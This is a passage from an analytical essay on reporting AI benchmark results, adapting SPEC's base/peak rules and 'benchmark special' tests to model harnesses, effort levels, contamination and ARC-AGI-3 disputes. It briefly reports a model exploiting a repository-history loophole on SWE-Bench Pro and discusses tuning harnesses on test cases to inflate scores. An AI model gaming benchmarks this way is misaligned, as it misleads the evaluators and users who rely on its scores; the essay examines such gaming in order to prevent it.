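SPEC's distinction between chips and systems applies well to agents. Epoch AI explains that Terminal-Bench results already refer to a combination of model and agent software. It considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. In either case, a report should name the harness and its version.

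Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example of how to describe a setup. The page lists the model's tools, its limits of 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million tokens re-read from a cache, and the fact that it sees its remaining budget after every turn. The page also says that the model has no network access and that Epoch AI deletes the later history of each code repository, which closes the loophole that GPT-5.6-sol used on SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI ran only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 were unreliable on its machines, and it estimates that omitting them has a negligible effect on scores.

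The page also has a dated changelog. Most updates in early 2026 were not expected to affect scores. But version 2.0.0, released on 12 February, changed the harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and now, by default, shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. Without version numbers, readers could easily have mistaken the rise for progress in the models.

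A report should also state how much of the model's earlier work remained available to it during a run. The harness or the provider may control this. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, replaced older turns with summaries. By default, OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 models do if it is available. The same harness can therefore give the newer models more of their earlier reasoning, which probably matters most on tasks with many turns.

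OpenAI's responses include a field showing which of the two modes the model actually used. Logging fields like this is safer than copying settings from a configuration file, because one host never received Epoch AI's effort setting. SPEC similarly requires testers to run its sysinfo tool, which inspects the machine.

### Memory, time limits and benchmark versions

Gian Segato's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how much the machine running the tools affects the score. It compares runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly its recommended processor power and memory and killed any task that used more. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest setting, which had no cap.

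Preventing crashes accounted for less than half of that gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but had no detectable effect on the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut failures by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, the model could install large software packages and run heavier tests. On one statistical task, some models start by installing the standard data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, and a score is hard to interpret if the limit isn't reported.

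The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic tested the effect rigorously only on its own models, though it saw signs of it in others. It noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this. It recommends reporting both the guaranteed resources and the limit at which the system kills a run. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points on such tests until evaluators document and match their setups.

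Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task a time limit of 8 hours, which the best models rarely or never reach. The published runs that McFadyen and colleagues examined had a median limit of 15 minutes, so a report needs to name both the benchmark and its version.

Corrections to the tasks can matter as much as resources. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them for version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, although the ranking barely changed. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came on tasks that had failed because of outdated environments, mismatched resources or faulty specifications. The maintainers now number versions to show whether old results still hold. A change in the first number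 means evaluators must rerun the models, a change in the second means they need only regrade existing answers, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

### When outsiders cannot repeat the run

AI developers also publish scores for unreleased models and internal harnesses. SPEC would not accept these as ordinary results. Its rules give the example of a compiler that is known only by an internal code name, is unavailable to customers, and often produces incorrect code. An internal harness may work well, but it is also unavailable to outsiders.

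The three-month rule would suit a product launch, where readers want to know what they can buy, but it would work poorly for safety testing, where evaluators may be helping to decide whether the company should release the model at all. Applying it there would exclude some of the most useful results. SPEC itself makes an exception for research on prototypes if researchers disclose how they departed from the rules and mark their figures as estimates.

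Retesting a hosted model depends on the provider keeping it running unchanged. SPEC mostly avoids this problem because someone who buys a computer can keep it and test it again. Models also become outdated quickly. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* already labels it a legacy model, although its knowledge cutoff is May 2026.

SPEC's 1.75% threshold for republishing would also be hard to apply. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. An evaluator who ran the benchmark once before a model update and once after it could not reliably detect a 2-point drop.

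When an evaluation cannot be repeated exactly, evaluators can still publish its logs. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for each question and internally links every evaluation to the exact version of the code that ran it. With logs like these, outsiders can check the grading, count refusals and look for cheating even after the provider has withdrawn the model, but they cannot tell whether a new run would give the same score. If some evidence must stay confidential, tairc suggests saying why, who may review it and which claims depend on it.

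The report should label any score that outsiders cannot repeat and give the reason, such as an unreleased model, an internal harness or a withdrawn snapshot. A developer can run an unreleased model in a public harness as well, with published settings, so that outsiders can repeat that run once the model is released. The developer could then update the label.

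## Reporting a common-settings result beside a tuned one

A developer that runs its model in both a public harness and its own will have two scores for the same benchmark and a reason to advertise the higher one. Computer makers face the same temptation when they choose how to compile a test program. SPEC has published pairs of scores, called base and peak, since the mid-1990s, and its rules for distinguishing them are detailed enough to borrow from.

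### How SPEC separates base from peak

SPEC distributes its test programs as source code, so someone has to decide how to compile them. The options range from no optimisation to customised settings for each program and even rewritten source code. SPEC acknowledges that any point in this range may seem arbitrary to people with different interests, and it allows two: base, for users who prefer a fairly simple build, and peak, for users who will put in more work to get better performance.

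For a base result, the tester must compile every program in a given language with the same compiler and libraries, and with the same options (which SPEC calls "flags") in the same order. The rule applies within a suite, a group of 12 to 14 programs that produce one overall score. A tester can choose one optimisation level for C++ and another for Fortran, and a program written in both languages gets both. But the tester may not raise the level for a single C++ program just to make that program run faster.

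Base also excludes two techniques that can be useful in peak. In feedback-directed optimisation, the tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data to see which parts of the code run most often, and compiles it again with that information. Even in peak, the sample must be the training data that SPEC supplies. An assertion flag gives the compiler information that can't be derived from the source code, for example that two pointers never refer to the same piece of memory. The compiler can then produce faster code, but the flag isn't safe as a common setting because it might make another legal program crash or give wrong answers.

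A base setting has to work on every program it covers. Some of SPEC's programs come from real applications that depart from the language standard in common ways, and they fail if the compiler optimises too aggressively. The tester may then have to turn off that optimisation for the other programs the setting covers too.

The main exception is the portability flag, which may differ from one program to the next even in base. SPEC normally approves one only if the program will not build and run without it. A typical portability flag tells a program the order in which the machine stores the bytes of a number. The committee prefers fixes that do not affect performance. A tester who argues that a program violates the language standard must cite the line of code and the relevant part of the standard. If the same problem occurs in several programs, the tester must use the same fix for all of them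 in base.

SPEC also limits the tuning allowed in peak results. In one of its examples, a compiler patch speeds up one C++ program and slows down another, so the tester compiles only the first with the patch. SPEC forbids this because a later tester must be able to build the whole suite with one command.

Testers must disclose base results but may omit peak results. A base result can also be reported as a peak result, but a peak result usually breaks the base rules. Each score's name includes "base" or "peak", as in SPECspeed2026_int_base and SPECspeed2026_int_peak, so anyone who copies the full name into a brochure includes the label.

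Both numbers can matter to a buyer. Suppose machine A scores 10 in base and 14 in peak, while machine B scores 12 and 13. A company that compiles all its software with one set of options should probably prefer B, while one with engineers to tune each program should probably prefer A.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, the AI speed benchmark from MLCommons, divides its results differently, into a closed and an open division. In the closed division, every company runs a model equivalent to the same reference model and must meet the same accuracy target. In the inference tests, for instance, a company may store the model's weights at lower numerical precision but may not retrain the model. These rules keep the comparison between machines fair, because nobody can win by picking an easier model. In the open division, companies perform the same task but may change or retrain the model,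 which allows new methods that the closed rules exclude.

A company can enter MLPerf's open division without entering the closed one, so there may be no common-settings result to compare with its tuned one. If it reports a tenfold speed-up, some of that could come from the chip and some from a smaller model. SPEC requires a base result with every peak result, which looks like the better rule for AI developers, who could otherwise publish only the tuned score.

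The two designs also hold different things constant. In SPEC's base, each vendor uses the same settings for every program, but competing vendors may use different compilers and flags. In MLPerf's closed division, the model stays the same across vendors. "Common settings" in an AI report could therefore mean the same settings for one model on every benchmark, or the same settings for every model on one benchmark. A developer that uses one effort level on ten benchmarks cannot pick the most flattering level for each, but its scores still are not comparable with those of a rival model run in another harness. A report that compares models needs to use the same settings across both models and benchmarks.

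### A base and a peak for AI evaluations

SPEC wrote its rules for compilers. Using "base" and "peak" for AI results is a proposal, not an established practice, but most of the rules have a fairly natural equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Setting | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | one version throughout | the same version as in base |
| Effort level | one for all benchmarks | chosen for each benchmark |
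| Token budget | one for all benchmarks, fixed in advance | chosen for each benchmark |
| Harness | one general harness | any disclosed harness that others can obtain |
| Attempts | the same number per task, averaged | any number, with the rule for combining them |
| Prompt | one general template | adapted to each benchmark with separate practice questions |

The row on attempts closely follows SPEC's practice. SPEC's testers run each program three times and take the median, or twice and take the slower run, so they can't report only their best run. The row on prompts combines the rules on training data and assertion flags. A prompt stating that every answer is a whole number acts much like an assertion flag. It might help on the domino problem, but it would mislead the model on a problem whose answer is a fraction. Even for peak results, tuning that works only on the benchmark is forbidden.

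Deciding whose settings base should use is harder. The provider's default effort level is a good candidate, because customers get it if they change nothing, and SPEC intends base for people who do not want to tune. But Anthropic's default changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so comparing the two at their defaults would mix a change of model with a change of setting. Asking every developer to run at "high" would not help, because each company decides what "high" means. An equal token budget has a clearer meaning, although models divide text into tokens differently and providers charge different prices per token.

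The benchmark's maintainers, or an independent evaluator comparing several models, should probably set one token cap for everybody, while each developer chooses one effort level for its model and keeps it on every benchmark. This resembles a SPEC run, in which SPEC fixes the work and the vendor chooses the compiler flags. A token budget is closer to the work, and an effort level is closer to a flag. If the developer has no preference, the evaluator can use the default effort level and say so. A developer that tests only its own model has to set the cap itself, and should write it down before seeing any scores. Otherwise it could try several caps and call the most favourable one "common".

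A single cap for every benchmark need not waste compute, even though scores on HealthBench level off much earlier than those on FrontierMath. A model that finishes a medical question after 3,000 tokens stops there, whatever the cap, unless the harness makes it continue. Where a single cap is still impractical, evaluators could copy SPEC's use of suites by grouping short questions separately from long agent tasks and setting a cap for each group. They would have to fix the groups in advance too, since a group containing a single benchmark would amount to peak tuning.

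AI evaluators also need a portability exception. A multiple-choice test needs no command line, a web-browsing test needs a browser, and some reasoning models have no adjustable temperature. Evaluators can still apply SPEC's criterion, which is whether the run would fail without the change or only score lower. A change the run needs in order to work belongs in base. The evaluator should note it in the report and make it on every benchmark that has the same problem. A change that only raises the score belongs in peak.

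Memory limits fall between these cases, because a tight limit can kill some runs and let others finish. SPEC will consider allowing one program a separate resource limit only if the tester cannot set that limit for all programs in the same language. An AI evaluator could likewise raise the memory limit for every task before making exceptions for individual tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

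ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, found that humans can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the foundation tested it in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI blamed the setup, in which the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model through the company's own interface with two extra features. One kept the model's reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarised old context instead of cutting it off. With these features, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

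ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By SPEC's criterion, OpenAI could not have claimed a portability exception, because the model ran without the two features, although it scored badly. But a shared interface may not be neutral. The Decoder reports that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already available through Claude's interface. If it had, the same harness left out more of one company's product than of another's.

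ARC Prize eventually decided to publish two separately labeled results, one for each harness in its official testing policy. The Standard harness gives every provider the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the provider's own context-management features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also often tests several effort levels.

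GPT-6 Astra had results under both harnesses in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a score and total cost for each effort level.

| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
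| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harness mattered more than the effort level. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort. Across effort levels, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but hardly changed with the adapter, so the gap between the harnesses was 36 points at max effort and 80 at low. Reporting both harnesses at only one effort level would have hidden how much the gap depends on effort.

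The tuned run with the adapter scored higher, yet it cost less at every effort level. On the cases that both harnesses solved, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the same things again. Max effort was also the cheapest level in both columns.

All twelve runs in the table cost more than ARC Prize's own rules allow. Its policy caps each evaluation run on the semi-private tasks, which it uses to test frontier models, at $10,000. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* give the same limit for the systems it displays. Neither the policy nor the Astra post explains why these runs exceeded the limit. An exception for an important model may be reasonable, but a common limit is useful only if the evaluator notes each exception.

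ARC Prize's two harnesses correspond only approximately to SPEC's base and peak. The adapter's features are the same for every game, so SPEC's rules would probably allow something like them in base, where vendors use their own compilers. The Standard harness is closer to MLPerf's closed division, because it is the same for all providers. According to Noqta, a technology blog, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every user of a provider's interface, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

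ARC Prize also tried a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG, which went further than the adapter by letting Astra write and run code. Astra used it to build tools for individual games. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

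### Which model leads

Scores for three models from October and November 2026 show what a reader could miss by looking at only one harness. The Standard scores below and the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
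| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 is inferred. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter results, so the 97.72% it gives for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter result too. An earlier figure of 79% for Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness circulated in November. Using it would leave the order unchanged.

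Fable 5.2 leads by about 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points with the adapter, where both models score near 100%. The adapter result is best read as a tie, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run and the earlier GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points across effort levels, in no clear order.

The 11-point lead is more substantial, but a difference in effort levels could account for some of it. GPT-6 Astra gained 8 points in the Standard harness between high and max effort, and Faisal does not report the effort levels or costs behind the November scores. If the two models ran at different levels, a rerun at comparable budgets might narrow or widen the gap.

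OpenAI's objection from July still has force, because the common setup clearly handicaps some models more than others. Moving from the adapter to the Standard harness lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30 and Fable 5.2's by probably about 16. But readers don't have to treat the Standard score as the limit of a model's ability, because the adapter column shows what the model can do with the features its developer designed for it. SPEC's peak results serve the same purpose. Dropping the common result would remove the only column in which all the models ran under the same conditions.

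Which column to rely on depends on the reader's purpose. A company building a product on OpenAI's interface can switch on retained reasoning, so the adapter score better reflects the performance it will get. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. A reader who doesn't share that view has less reason to care about GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, though the score still shows how much the model depends on the software around it.

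The reply to OpenAI's objection works only if readers see both numbers with their labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era on the strength of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, although ARC Prize had published the 62.7% on the same day. ARC Prize itself combines the two harnesses in one column of its results list. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its Standard score, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its adapter score. Someone comparing the two would see a gain of 92 points in two months. In the Standard harness the gain was about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the other 37 came from the change of harness. SPEC puts the label in the name of the score, and doing the same here, with separate columns for "ARC-AGI-3 standard" and "ARC-AGI-3 adapter", would prevent this mistake.

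## Telling general tuning from tuning to the benchmark

A peak result may use settings chosen for one test, but not tuning that helps only on that test, which SPEC calls a "benchmark special". Such tuning raises the published score without speeding up the customer's own work. It is hard to distinguish from legitimate tuning, which also often begins with an engineer investigating why a benchmark runs slowly. SPEC and the TPC developed their current rules after disputes over particular products.

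### matrix300 and a ninefold gain

SPEC's first suite included a program called matrix300, which only multiplied matrices. According to the teaching text *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a single line of the program took up 99% of its running time. Several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed it up.

The technique was blocking. A processor has a small, fast memory called a cache and a much larger, slower main memory. A simple matrix multiplication sweeps through whole rows and columns, so the cache has often discarded a number by the time the processor needs it again. With blocking, the compiler rearranges the loops so that the program works on one small tile of the matrix at a time. Each tile fits in the cache, so the processor waits much less for main memory.

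On an IBM Powerstation 550, the improved compiler made matrix300 run more than nine times faster, at 729.8 times the speed of the reference machine. The other programs ran at roughly 30 to 140 times the reference speed, and eight of the suite's ten programs gained essentially nothing. SPEC's overall score is the geometric mean of the ten program scores, so a ninefold gain on one program raises it by about 25% (9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25). SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992.

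Blocking is a sound technique that also speeds up real scientific programs, so it would probably be legal under SPEC's current rules. The testers passed special flags to the compiler for matrix300 and one other program, which today would be ordinary peak tuning. Banning the compiler would have been the wrong remedy because the fault was mostly in the test. SPEC had included matrix300 to test the memory system, and the program hardly did that after blocking.

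### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, charged that Oracle had added an option called discrete transactions to its database purely to inflate results on TPC-A, the TPC's first benchmark. Tech Monitor reported that the option shortened the processing for each transaction by bypassing many of the database's integrity features, leaving just enough of them to run TPC-A. Standish thought that very few customers, if any, could use the option in a production system. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital had all published results using the option.

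Oracle said it had followed the rules, and Shanley grants that it had some justification. The TPC required commercially available software, which Oracle's was, and there was no rule about benchmark specials. The TPC never decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special, but in September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which bans any technology or pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and that has no corresponding use in real applications. The clause took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the clause and withdrew all its results by October.

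The mention of pricing was sensible because TPC results include the price of the system, which in the early years had to cover a terminal for every simulated user. Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, recalls that vendors soon created special terminals that were surprisingly cheap.

"Primary purpose" is a hard standard to apply, though, because it depends on why a company built something, which outsiders can rarely establish. SPEC's newer rules depend mostly on what a method does.

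### The Intel compiler ruling

SPEC's CPU 2017 suite includes 623.xalancbmk_s, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. In early 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had sped it up by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a narrowly applicable transformation. The ruling also covered the version of the program that measures throughput. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation and attached a notice to the existing ones, which it kept for historical reference. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results carry the notice and that the affected compiler versions are 2022.0 to 2023.0.

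TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimisation could have raised the overall integer score by 9% for speed and around 4% for throughput. The suite has ten programs, so a 9% overall gain from one of them means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10 ≈ 2.4). The same calculation gives about 1.5 times for throughput.

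ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with nearly identical processor cores. The newer one had higher clock speeds and used a compiler without the optimisation. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk.

Readers could not avoid the effect of this optimisation by relying on base scores. In one of the flagged results, for a Tyrone server, xalancbmk scored 14.4 in both base and peak. The optimisation was part of the compiler, so the common settings triggered it. If Phoronix's estimate held for that server, its base score of 8.48 would have been about 7.8 without the optimisation.

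Intel said it respected SPEC's decision. SPEC's notice does not describe the transformation, so outsiders cannot easily judge how narrow it was.

### SPEC's definition and its four tests

The SPEC CPU 2026 rules define a "benchmark special" as a performance method fitted so artificially or narrowly to one of SPEC's programs that it has no reasonable use in real software written by other people. The definition also covers "magic numbers", constants built into a method, such as the loop length at which an optimisation switches on. SPEC gives four tests for identifying a benchmark special.

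| Test | Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | The method is a special | It detects the benchmark, for example by name or file path; the compiler contains some of the benchmark's code, inputs or outputs; or the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation |
| B | The method is not a special | It speeds up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75% |
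| C | Evidence of a special | Its preconditions are too specific for real programs, or it would not reasonably trigger in them or speed them up |
| D | Evidence against a special | It works across a common class of programs or on very different pieces of code; any program shows the 1.75% gain; its magic numbers are nearly optimal for some real program; or a community compiler has accepted it |

Tests A and B are objective, while C and D call for judgment. SPEC uses C and D when a method meets both A and B or neither. To pass Test B, a company compares the median of ten runs with the method on and off. SPEC must be able to review the source code and inputs, and nobody may alter the real-world program to resemble the benchmark.

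The ban on using information from the benchmark has an important exception, which SPEC calls flag mining. Testers may try as many combinations of compiler flags as they like on the benchmark programs and keep the fastest. This does use information from the benchmark, but the flags belong to a compiler that anyone can use, and a customer could run the same search on a different program. By contrast, other customers can't use a new optimisation that a company writes around the data layout of one SPEC program.

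### Prompts, harnesses and training data

Applying these tests to AI evaluations is a proposal, as it was with base and peak, but they give clear results for some practices.

| Practice | Classification |
|---|---|
| Fitting a prompt to a benchmark with separate practice questions | Peak tuning |
| Switching on features that the developer's own products use | Peak tuning, or base if every benchmark gets them |
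| Choosing a token budget or other setting by its score on the test items | Peak tuning, with a score that is probably too high |
| Giving the model a general tool, such as a code interpreter | Peak tuning |
| Building a harness around one test's format | Unclear |
| Training on tasks that imitate the test | Unclear |
| Putting answers or hints from the test items into a prompt or harness | Special |
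| Training on the test questions or near copies | Special |

Fitting a prompt to a task is the closest match to choosing flags. A customer with a few hundred legal contracts to classify can write a prompt and check it on some of them, just as an evaluator can for a benchmark. A prompt that includes the formula needed for one benchmark question fails Test A, because its author could have known to include it only from seeing the benchmark.

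*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) discloses that three settings of its system were chosen by comparing scores on the same 400 public tasks used for its later comparisons. SPEC would call this flag mining and allow it. But AI scores vary more from run to run than SPEC's timings, so the highest score is often partly due to chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 3 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the setting on some of the tasks and reporting its score on the rest.

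The problem is worse when a program does the tuning. In harness evolution, an AI agent studies failed runs, rewrites the harness, tests it and repeats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies let the agent use a benchmark's test cases and then reported the final score on the same benchmark. They repeated this procedure on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, and gave simpler methods the same budget of five rounds.

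With access to the test cases, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks on a single run, compared with 67.6% for the original harness. Running the original harness five times and keeping any run that passed the tests gave 82.0%. Without the test cases, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original, at 67.4% against 68.2%, and for GPT-5.4 the score fell by more than 5 points. The evolved harnesses also generalised poorly to tasks not used in the search. Most of the gains that methods that evolve harnesses report on Terminal-Bench therefore probably come from making several attempts with access to the test cases.

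Wang and colleagues did find large gains on long games, where revising the harness for each game beat a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3. Under another of SPEC's rules, a tool may watch a program while it runs and speed it up, but may not carry anything over to a later run of the same program. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra was free to write a maze solver during a game. If an evaluator saves the solver and starts the game again, the second score no longer measures how the model handles an unfamiliar game. The evaluator could still publish that score if they count both runs, and everything spent on them, as one attempt.

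### How narrow can a harness be?

To make a point, the ARC Prize Foundation built a harness that is plainly tuned to its own benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the benchmark, the harness scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. It fails Test A in the same way as a compiler that contains a benchmark's expected output.

The report calls this task-specific overfitting and distinguishes it from domain-specific overfitting, which covers systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The evidence on domain-specific overfitting is more mixed than the report suggests. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one of these, the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the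 game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. Neither game is among the three the foundation lists as targets, so the harness seems to have transferred to one new game and failed on another. The foundation nevertheless concludes that gains on games the builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

Under Test D, success on a very different game in the same suite would count in the harness's favour. Test B is stricter, and the nearest equivalent there would be a gain on an unrelated task, such as learning to use unfamiliar software. Without such a result, the fair label is "unclear".

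It helps to test each part of a harness separately, as SPEC does with each compiler optimisation. Faisal describes the entry that won the first milestone prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. The entry converts the state of each game into Python and lets a small open model write and run code to play. The code interpreter would help with many other tasks, but the converter was written for one format. An evaluator can run the system without the converter to measure how much of the score depends on it.

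OpenAI has a good case that its two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, are general, because it relies on both in its main products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. This is a better defence than Oracle had, since Oracle could show only that customers were able to buy discrete transactions. The settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. But OpenAI's post gives a before-and-after score only for ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't establish how much the settings help elsewhere.

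### Training on the test and on its look-alikes

A model trained on the test questions carries information that could only have come from the benchmark, so it fails Test A. A developer can pick up these questions by accident when collecting training text from the web, but the resulting score is just as misleading as if the developer had included them on purpose. Near copies, such as the same problem with different names and numbers, should be treated the same way if solving one gives away the method for the other.

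Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark is harder to classify. *ARC-AGI-3* treats training on many synthetic games in the benchmark's style as domain-specific overfitting. But people also learn mathematics by practising problems like those on the exam, and some of what they learn is useful elsewhere.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) shows how differently a harness and a trained model can behave here. Computer programs generate its puzzles from a common library of 160 basic functions. Several harness methods stored notes and code as they worked through a stream of these puzzles, but none measurably improved results on puzzles held back from the stream. In one case a stronger model, GLM, wrote all the notes and solved 98% of the stream, but a Qwen model given the notes could not use them.

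Before training, the Qwen model solved 18 of the 100 held-back puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup. After training in which it learned from an expert's guidance, it solved 47 to 52. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, but the trained model also scored well above the 31 it had earlier solved in the simpler setup.

The model hadn't just memorised answers, because the puzzles were new. But they were built from the same 160 functions as the training puzzles, so the result can't show whether the model reasons better or has only become good at this kind of puzzle. To tell which, an evaluator would need a test built without those functions.

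### Testing what nobody can switch off

SPEC's uplift test depends on being able to turn a method off. ServeTheHome could see the effect of Intel's optimisation because a later compiler lacked it. The same approach works for prompts, tools and harnesses, which an evaluator can remove and put back. It doesn't work for behaviour a model learned in training, because nobody can simply delete the effect of a few thousand training examples from a finished model, and retraining a frontier model without them would be very expensive. Such behaviour is also hard to find by inspection. A line of compiler code that checks for the name "xalancbmk" is clear evidence of tuning to the benchmark, but a model can respond differently to familiar questions without any part of it looking like a check.

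Evaluators need a held-out variant of the benchmark, a set of new tasks that test the same skill at the same difficulty and that neither the model's developer nor the harness's builder has seen. A model that has the skill should score about as well on the variant, while one that has memorised the public questions should score worse.

Some benchmark bodies already base scores on tasks they haven't published. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores on ARC-AGI-2 only from its semi-private and private tasks, 120 of each. For ARC-AGI-3, it made 25 games public and held back 110. Half of those 110 are semi-private because the foundation has to send them through AI companies' interfaces to test their models, which creates a small risk that the games leak and become less useful as a held-out test.

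The TPC tried something similar after a dispute over its TPC-D benchmark, which had a fixed set of database queries. Some vendors precompiled parts of the test, although the databases being tested are meant to answer questions that nobody has prepared for. The TPC split the benchmark in two, and the industry shunned the version that allowed precompiling. The TPC then planned to randomise the queries in TPC-D's successor. Morgan was not sure that this would stop the practice, and the results from *Continual-ARC* suggest that AI evaluators should share the doubt, because a developer who can't store the answers to random questions can still train on the generator that produces them.

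A lower score on the variant does not prove that a model overfitted the public test. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics. These differences alone could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. To check for overfitting, the evaluator has to compare the model's drop with those of other models.

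Suppose a model scores 80% on the public questions and 70% on the variant, while comparable models lose only 2 points on average. Its excess drop is 8 points. With 200 questions in each set, the margin of error is also about 8 points, so the result would justify little more than suspicion. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin would be about 4 points, and the result would be hard to explain by chance. If the comparison models had also seen the public questions, the true effect would be larger than 8 points.

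AI evaluators should not adopt SPEC's 1.75% threshold either, because agents' scores can vary by more than that between runs. They would do better to require that the gain on held-out tasks exceed the margin of error.

For each tuned prompt, tool or harness, a report should state which test items the builders had seen, whether they used scores on those items to make design choices, and how the system scores on held-out tasks with and without it. The developer should also disclose how it searched the model's training data for test questions and whether it trained the model on tasks made to resemble the benchmark. A report without held-out results can still include the tuned score, but it should not describe the gain as an improvement in the model's general ability.

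## Reporting attempts, selection and uncertainty

Even when a report fully describes a system and its tuning, the score depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts. The five runs on the domino problem scored 0%, 20% or 100%, depending on which of three rules was used. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts there were, which ones counted and how much chance could have changed the score.

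### Scoring ten attempts at one task

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and gets three right. Its single-attempt score, pass@1, is 30%. Pass@5 is the chance that five attempts drawn at random from the ten include a right one. For *n* attempts with *c* correct, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

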